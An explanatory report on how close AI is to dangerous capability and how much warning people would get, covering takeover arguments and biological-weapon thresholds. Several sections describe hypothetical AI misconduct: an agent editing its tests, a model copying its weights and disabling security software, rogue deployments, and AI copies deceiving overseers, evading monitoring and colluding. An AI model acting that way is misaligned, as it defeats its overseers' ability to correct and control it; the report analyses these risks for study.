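# Warning signs and timing of AI danger as systems approach human-level capability

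## What do "human-level AI", "warning sign" and "warning period" mean?

Researchers disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) must be before it could become seriously dangerous. Some think the danger begins only with machines far more capable than any person. Others think it begins earlier, with machines that roughly match people, or that outdo them at a few risky things such as breaking into computers. If the danger begins late, governments and companies will first have a long period of visibly strong but manageable AI in which to prepare. If it begins early, that period may be short, or part of it may already have passed. So researchers also ask what observations would show that AI is close to becoming dangerous, and how long people would then have to respond.

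### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*Human-level AI* is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people do, about as well as they do. Cognitive work covers more or less anything a person could do through a screen and keyboard, such as programming, planning, research and persuasion, but not physical labour. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

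"Human-level" is ambiguous because, as the physicist Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human*, it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. He prefers to describe AGI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top humans. Autonomy is the easiest of these to forget, but a model that can run a project unattended for a week poses a different risk from one that can only answer exam questions like an expert.

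The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, distrusts the label too. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that weak AIs will show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. AI can cross that range quickly in a single skill. MIRI notes that within about a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But AI crosses the human range at different dates for different skills, so one system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. This *uneven ability* makes "human-level" a wide band, which begins when AI passes people at the first important skills and ends when it passes them at the last.

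At their best, current AI systems are very capable. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, illustrates the lower edge. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than people needed when they first played the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. The July score came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding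 open problem in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of that weakness to the software around the model. OpenAI tripled the score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it went. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 62.7% with the standard set-up by September. That is still well below the score of a person who has never seen the games. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December, but only with a special set-up. So where a system falls in the range of human ability depends partly on how people run it, and a wide gap with humans can close in months.

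### Misalignment and loss of control

*Misalignment* is an AI's pursuit of ends that its developers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers shape a modern AI's aims indirectly. They take a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers called weights, and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise a score. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and an AI can sometimes raise it without doing what they want. For example, if engineers reward a coding agent (an AI that carries out programming tasks by itself) whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent may learn to write good programs or to edit the tests. Nobody can reliably determine an AI's aims from its weights, so the engineers may not find out which it learned until the agent encounters a situation unlike its training. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which an AI does exactly what a malicious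 user asks. It also comes in degrees, from an agent that edits tests to one that works for months to escape its developers' control.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their intentions. Misalignment alone does not cause it, because engineers who catch the agent that edits tests can retrain it or switch it off. They lose control if a misaligned AI can prevent this, for instance by hiding its activity or copying itself to machines they cannot reach. Loss of control might begin with a *rogue deployment*, a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), the directors of the institute, an essay forum that the AI company opened in September 2026, named loss of control as a possible danger of future systems that improve themselves.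 Aguirre goes further and argues that superintelligence would be uncontrollable by its nature, because people could neither understand nor predict it. The definition leaves open whether an AI no more capable than its overseers could escape them.

### Signs, alarms, shots and thresholds

Writers on AI risk often use "warning" for quite different things. A *warning sign* is any observation that should raise one's estimate that dangerous AI is near. It can be technical, and only a few specialists may know of it. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two researchers at Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become worryingly less transparent. People oversee such models partly by reading the reasoning they write out, so a decline in transparency makes misbehaviour easier to miss. Careful readers could accept the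 finding and still disagree about how much it should change their estimates.

A *fire alarm* is a signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act, so that nobody looks foolish for acting. People who smell smoke in an office may stay at their desks because nobody else has left. When the alarm rings, they all know that the others hear it too, and they can leave without embarrassment. There is no agreed fire alarm for AI. A joint public finding by the American and Chinese governments that a model had become too dangerous to run might serve as one, but researchers dispute whether anything less would.

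A *warning shot* is an event that shows the danger to many people at once and causes harm, or nearly does, but falls short of catastrophe. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was one for nuclear power. For AI, a clear case would be a company catching its model copying its own weights to an outside server after the model had disabled the security software in the way. That would show that the model was both capable and misaligned. An agent that occasionally writes insecure code would not count, since most people would attribute it to sloppiness. Even a clear warning shot can fail as a fire alarm if the people who see it draw opposite lessons.

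A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that a company or government names in advance and ties to stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, the AI Safety Levels set up by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pair levels of dangerous ability with the protections each would require. In an interview quoted by MIRI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that level 3 could easily arrive "this year or next year". A test result that crosses a threshold is also a warning sign, but one that people have already decided how to respond to, at a time when they had less at stake in the decision.

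### The warning period

The *warning period* is the time between the first sign that would justify action and the last moment at which action could still prevent catastrophe. It begins when the sign appears, even if nobody notices. It ends before the catastrophe, perhaps long before. For example, if an AI has copied itself to thousands of machines that nobody can find, people may be unable to stop it even before it does any visible harm.

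People have to get through several steps in that time. They must notice the sign and satisfy themselves that it is real. Those with the power to act must agree on what to do. Then they must do it, which could mean building safeguards, passing a law or shutting down computers in several countries. The warning period is usable only if

warning period > time to notice + time to agree + time to act.

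The sum is accurate only if each step starts after the previous one ends. If steps overlap, as when officials draft an order while experts still argue over the evidence, the response takes less time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the warning period is 18 months. Evaluators test new models only occasionally and take 4 months to notice the sign. Companies and governments then take 9 months to agree that the sign justifies a halt, and 8 more to carry it out. The response takes 21 months and comes 3 months too late. If they had agreed on a capability threshold beforehand, and this cut the 9 months of argument to 2, the response would take 14 months, with 4 months to spare. Better testing alone would help less. Even if evaluators noticed the sign on the first day, the response would still take 17 months, with 1 month to spare.

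The length of the warning period depends largely on *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which writers call fast or slow depending on how long it takes. How long a response takes depends on institutions, and people can shorten that time in advance. Nobody will know how long the warning period was until it is over, so anyone planning for it has to allow for a range of lengths, including short ones.

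### How old the question is, and how near the date

The worry is almost as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described how machines might outstrip people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one. Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". As quoted in a later book on Bookmate, he wrote that the first such machine would be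 the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Leading researchers now predict human-level AI within a few years, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, which means about 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year his estimate was three to five years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* profile. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test, which hardly any human could pass, is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

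Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder and an early champion of the term AGI, sets a lower bar. In a podcast excerpted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can do at least the kinds of thinking ordinary people do. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and superintelligence goes beyond that. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he would require a system to pass tests of all the typical human cognitive tasks, and would then require that teams of people with full access to it search for months without finding a weak point. 凤凰网科技 reports that in September 2026 Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

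Hassabis and Legg differ more than their dates suggest, because Hassabis's test corresponds to Legg's full AGI, not his minimal AGI. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s, although he made that estimate before most of the advances of 2026.

Other definitions move the date much more. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman declared that the age of AGI had begun, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg replied that it was too early to say so. He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which is the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. LEAP, a panel of experts and practised forecasters, uses a much stricter definition: AI must beat top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026)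 gives the panel's median date for that as 2050.

Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about their dates, but AI company leaders' recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that the public, professional forecasters and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, but only slightly, as what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. This record is short and covers only short-range forecasts, but if Hassabis's two to three years lengthened in the same proportion, AGI in his demanding sense would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

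## Could AIs no more capable than people overpower humanity?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AIs no more capable than people could overpower humanity. His *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether AIs would want to do this and asks what would happen if a great many human-level AIs tried.

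### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky starts with a single human-level AI, no cleverer than a good scientist, engineer or trader. Its developer can copy it, and because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, the computers that trained the first one can run hundreds of millions of copies. Those copies can earn money to buy computers for more copies, and some can look for ways to run AI more cheaply, which increases the number further. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as big as the human one. If the AIs then acted together against people, they could win through numbers and resources, even if none of them had an idea that a person couldn't have had.

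The argument depends on how fast the AI population grows, not on how fast each AI thinks. A country needs decades to raise and educate another hundred million engineers, but a company with a trained model needs only enough computers to run that many copies.

People could still switch the computers off, so hostile AIs would need a place to run that people couldn't reach. Karnofsky suggests several ways they could get one. They could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers and buy property for them. They could exploit security holes in their own company's computers to appear to be working while they did something else. If they already operated military drones, they could defend a site or make a deal with a government. From a base like this they could make money, design weapons and recruit more allies, and outsiders might not grasp the threat until the base had become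 hard to attack. None of this takes superhuman insight, and criminals and spies already do much of it.

Karnofsky also doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few AIs. He describes a world with plenty of computing power and little AI running on it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single escaped AI could hack or rent the spare machines and run copies of itself on them.

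### How many copies?

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI able to transform the world. He assumes that the first such AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that each copy needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The number of copies that the training compute could run for a year is

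copies = training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year).

Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run a little over 300 million copies for a year each, which matches Karnofsky's figure. He points out that this is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. This headcount understates the available labour, since a copy that runs day and night works over four times the hours of a full-time worker.

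The answer moves in proportion to either input:

| Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3 billion |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 30 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3 billion |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 30 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3 million |

How many copies can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If the company did its 10³⁰ operations in four months instead of a year, the machines it used could run almost a billion copies at once.

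Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky notes that if human-level AI arrived later, developers could run more copies because they would have more computing power. By the same logic, they could run fewer if it arrived earlier. If it comes around 2028, as Hassabis thinks possible, its developers will probably have trained it with much less than 10³⁰ operations. If they used 10²⁸, and the computing power needed to run each copy stayed the same, they could run about 3 million copies, enough for an army but hardly enough to rival humanity.

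A reader discussing *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the forum LessWrong checked the claim differently. The computing power used to train a language model could generate about as much text as the model read in training, to within a factor of ten. If the model read 30 trillion words and a person thinks about one word per second, that would be about a million years of human thought, roughly 300 times less than Karnofsky's figure. The reader expected this total to level off as developers ran out of text, but said that training on simulated experience might change that.

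Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives a range from thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computing power a competent AI worker will need, and because companies won't run millions of workers that keep making mistakes. But a low starting number could rise. Qureshi cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the computing power needed to run a copy fell that fast, the same computers could run ten times as many copies after 27 months. So if Karnofsky's starting number is ten times too high, his argument may be only about two years early.

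Where the copies run matters as much as how many there are. Karnofsky's 300 million copies start on machines owned by the company that trained them, where staff can in principle watch them. A rogue deployment starts with whatever chips it can steal or rent. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough for ten copies at Karnofsky's rate, so a thousand stolen chips would run ten thousand copies at most. A hundred million copies would need ten million chips and roughly ten gigawatts of electricity, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors and far too much to hide in a rented warehouse. Better chips and software would reduce the requirement, but AIs that rivalled humanity in numbers would probably have to run mostly in data centres that people had built and thought they controlled.

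### Does it take superintelligence?

In an older argument, the number of AIs hardly matters. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, it could hack software worldwide, manipulate people, quickly become rich and invent weapons that no army could resist. It would also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. People who hold this view think that switching on such a system before solving alignment would be irreversible.

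MIRI agrees, and offers a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. It asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, but it expects the scientists to find ways to do fewer and quicker ones. It compares the resulting conflict to a modern army fighting one from the 11th century.

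MIRI's argument doesn't depend on human-level AI being safe. MIRI concentrates on superintelligence because it doesn't expect AI to stay near human level for long. Transistors can already switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. If MIRI is right, the stage when many copies of a human-level AI are the main threat will be brief, and more dangerous systems will follow.

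In discussion of MIRI's essay, some critics who share much of MIRI's worry objected that this stage might last several years. They argued that by the time superintelligence arrived, people would have had years of help from human-level AIs with safety research and computer security, and everyone would have seen what such AIs could do. MIRI's defenders replied that methods that work on AIs too weak to take over may fail on AIs strong enough to do so, and that people will get only one chance to find out. The critics agreed that a first critical test can't be avoided, but saw no general reason to expect failure, since engineers often build things that work in conditions they couldn't fully test.

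Karnofsky's argument complicates the critics' hope, because the human-level AIs that would do the safety research are the same AIs that might rebel. A long stage near human level helps people a great deal if they can trust those AIs, or at least watch them closely. Otherwise, it gives the AIs more time to gain influence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a threshold somewhere between human-level AI and superintelligence. As *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises his model, the systems to worry about outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. Because current AI is better at some tasks than others, this may be the most realistic of the three thresholds. Karnofsky's assumption that the copies are uniformly human-level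 is a simplification, and it probably understates their abilities.

### The "normal technology" objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both versions. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think power is what matters. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think it doesn't follow automatically from intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

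On this account, people lose control only if more capable AI first gains more power and then uses that power against them. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to prevent the second by aligning the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to make payments, so a bank can withhold that access. Engineers can also add circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit, and make its actions reversible.

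They add that organisations hand over responsibility gradually. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the 2% chance of an asteroid strike that astronomers announced in early 2025, which further measurements soon resolved.

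Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is wrong to compare AI with unaided people, because people will have AI too. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, hostile AIs will find it harder to recruit human allies. But the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario can also pay people, and taking a well-paid job from an anonymous client may not seem to be against anyone's interests.

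*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point about physical limits. A theorem gives nobody control over the physical world until someone uses it to build something, and an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still can't make a weapon without materials and a laboratory. The paper lists the usual replies: existing knowledge may be enough for a catastrophe, a purely digital attack needs no laboratory, an AI can get past institutional checks by manipulating people, and automated laboratories speed up experiments. The first two matter most for human-level AIs, which in Karnofsky's scenario don't need to discover anything new.

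Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed one part of their case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson concluded that AI was not really normal, partly because dangerous new abilities can surprise even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who can cause harm without first reorganising a business. They rely instead on the balance between attack and defence. For years, automatic bug-finding programs have found security flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match. Although anyone could download these programs, they became mainly tools of defence, because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan still don't expect a smooth transition, and they name schools, hospitals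 and power grids as poorly defended.

The concession is about human attackers, but it also applies to rogue AIs. A rogue deployment doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it either.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself, and will become so capable that today's claims about what it can't do will no longer matter. That may be right, but it is an argument about superintelligence, and it gives no reason to think that human-level AIs could get past the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

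A better reply for the human-level case is that people may remove the limits on AIs themselves. Companies will want agents that can spend money, change software and negotiate with suppliers, because such agents are more useful. Qureshi notes that AIs have a better chance of disempowering people if people have already put them in crucial economic roles. Narayanan and Kapoor foresee the temptation to let AI handle whole jobs, but they expect market forces and regulation to keep people in control. Market forces would discourage companies from using an agent that often made expensive mistakes, but would do much less to stop them using one that worked well for years while waiting for an opportunity to take power. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though an AI that controls weapons needs fewer steps to gain power than almost any other.

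If power comes mainly from numbers, money and organisation, AIs may not need to be superintelligent to gain it. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation about defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals. By that definition, the most intelligent people would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, which is not what people mean by the word. But Patel still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without any single AI that outthinks everyone. The sceptics' best point, that intelligence is not the same as power, therefore counts more against Bostrom than against Karnofsky.

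### Would the AIs still need people?

AIs that killed everyone would have nobody to run the power stations. One LessWrong reader estimated that they would first need at least many thousands of humanoid robots, and probably no more than a million, to generate power, drive lorries and build more robots. The reader thought existing robots were very far from that. Another replied that the AIs could use salvaged parts and existing chips for thirty years before they had to make their own. Both were discussing extinction, and AIs that ruled through people and kept them working would need far fewer robots.

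Even much stronger AIs might not want to destroy humanity. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes a superintelligence that is misaligned, greedy and stronger than humans, but still calls the usual story of "power + misalignment = doom" incomplete. Feudal lords were much stronger than their serfs, but had a reason to keep them alive because they took tribute from them. MIRI answers that people stopped keeping horses for work once they had cars, and turned many of the surplus horses into glue. Horses lost their value because something else could do all their work. AIs that lacked good robots would still need human hands, so in the early period they would have more reason to dominate people than to exterminate them. Domination would still be a defeat in Karnofsky's sense.

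### Which premises carry the argument?

Karnofsky's arithmetic makes a large population of AIs plausible. Whether it could win depends on premises that the arithmetic doesn't touch.

Karnofsky begins by supposing that AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity, which assumes that they share an aim. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. But identical copies can still want different things. If each copy of a trading agent cares only about the profits in its own account, the copies are rivals. They become natural allies if they all want the same state of the world, such as one in which nobody can retrain any of them. Models from different companies have less in common. When critics suggest that rival AIs would keep one another in check, Karnofsky answers that only the total strength of AIs against humans matters, but that is true only if the AIs would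 rather side with one another than with their owners.

The AIs must also coordinate without anyone noticing. Karnofsky suggested they might simply email one another. A reader on LessWrong replied that an overseer could read the mailboxes, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans. The reader expected companies to use AI tools to watch their AIs closely, because companies want workers who serve them. Karnofsky answered that nobody could assume such oversight would work. If investigators catch one copy plotting, they can run it again thousands of times to learn how the other copies would behave, which they can't do with human conspirators. But copies may need to say very little to one another, since each can predict what an identical copy would do in its place.

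Another reader remarked that slave revolts have historically failed. Karnofsky prefers the comparison with civil wars, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see enough others will join them. Both kinds of event have happened, so history is weak evidence either way. The agent incidents of 2026 are better evidence of how real AIs behave together.

Finally, an attack can succeed only if the defenders lack AI good enough to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to have such AI and also to be able to examine a suspect model's internals. But a company's best available guard may be another copy of the suspect model. If all the copies share a hidden aim, the guard shares it too and is useless. The company could use an older or unrelated model instead, but that model might be less able to spot the deception.

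How well defenders elsewhere could resist an attack depends on how far their AI lags behind the attacker's. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that access to advanced AI, its cost, its speed and the gap between the best systems and the rest all matter. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the leading models and the publicly available ones at a few months at most. Defenders could catch up in that time before a slow attack, but until they do, a company's newest internal model may face only weaker AI outside the company.

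A human leader would remove most of these difficulties, and AIs no more capable than people might be enough for that leader to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company, and that this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AIs alone. A president or chief executive could order the copies to work together, so the copies would need no secret aim of their own. The leader would already have use of the computers and could deny the best models to anyone who might resist.

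## Which serious dangers can arrive before general human-level ability?

An AI could be dangerous while it still failed at much of what an ordinary office worker does. Someone who wanted to shut down hospitals or start an epidemic might need its help with only one or two skills. A leader who wanted to use AI to seize a country would need systems that could do many kinds of work.

### Why one skill can be enough

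Ordinary work demands reliability, and many kinds of attack don't. A bookkeeper who gets one account in ten wrong soon loses the job, but a hacker can fail almost every time if failure costs nothing. Suppose an AI agent breaks into any given company with probability p, and tries n companies whose defences are unrelated. The chance that it gets into at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An AI agent that succeeds in 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Nobody would employ such an unreliable agent for ordinary work, but a criminal could make money with it. Repeated attempts are practical only when each failure wastes little time or material. A failed break-in may take a few seconds of computing, whereas a failed laboratory experiment uses up weeks of work and scarce materials, so unreliable AI helps hackers more than it helps people trying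 to make biological weapons.

People can also make up for what an AI lacks. An AI that can't plan a campaign, rent premises or choose a target is still useful to a person who can do those things but can't write the software.

Some dangerous skills also improve unusually fast. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a task if a computer can check each result, such as whether a program broke into a system. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model at such tasks, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. No computer can check whether a new pathogen would spread among people, which probably helps explain why AI has advanced further towards dangerous ability in hacking than in biology.

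### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two of the company's capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to do catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one.

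CB-1 is about how many people could cause a disaster, and CB-2 is about how bad it could be. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) raises the concern that novel weapons might do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

In September 2026 Anthropic treated both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, but judged that neither had reached CB-2. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The CB-1 classification is partly a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has reached CB-1, so it applies the matching safeguards anyway.

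A model's ability can be uneven even within one subject, as Mythos 5.1 shows. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. But experts who worked with it on open-ended scenarios found that it made tenfold errors, presented guesses as figures and kept returning to the same design. The biologists gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, the rating for help that only a world-leading expert could provide.

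Users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while less knowledgeable users carried them forward. This gives some protection against novices, because they need the most help and are least able to tell when the model is wrong.

In another, less reassuring exercise, Anthropic and a partner gave five biologists with PhDs, each working with a specialist in using AI, 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This is relevant to CB-2, which is about replacing an expert, but a plan is much easier to produce than a working result, and few plant pathologists are among the world's leading specialists.

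The later models improved only modestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no improvement on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes results from a similar planning exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, which had come out seven weeks earlier. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have put the model above that threshold. He also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

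A model that falls below CB-2 can still help a capable team. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model couldn't yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. In June, it thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could help such groups significantly. It still placed the model below CB-2, but called the judgement much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so the February and September judgements aren't strictly comparable.

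The models may have CB-1 abilities, so much depends on their safeguards. Anthropic releases the same model as Fable, which anyone can use and which has strong filters on biology and hacking, and as Mythos, which has looser filters for vetted organisations. The filters have to separate dangerous research from useful research that looks much the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for biological research that might have helped weapons development. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, and stopped it.

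Safeguards can also fail by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters didn't run on some of Anthropic's traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Nothing suggests that contractors used the gap to make a weapon, but it lasted eleven months at a company that takes this risk more seriously than most.

### A trial with 153 novices

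Test scores don't show what a person could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

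The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

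AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Growing cells came closest to showing an effect. In that task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a gap that chance could plausibly explain, but the gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though few people in either group finished.

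The result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had little power to find a difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they later pooled the data from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but is compatible with a moderate one.

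The study by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Part of what held participants back was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors in text and data, where models have improved most. People are also getting better at using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

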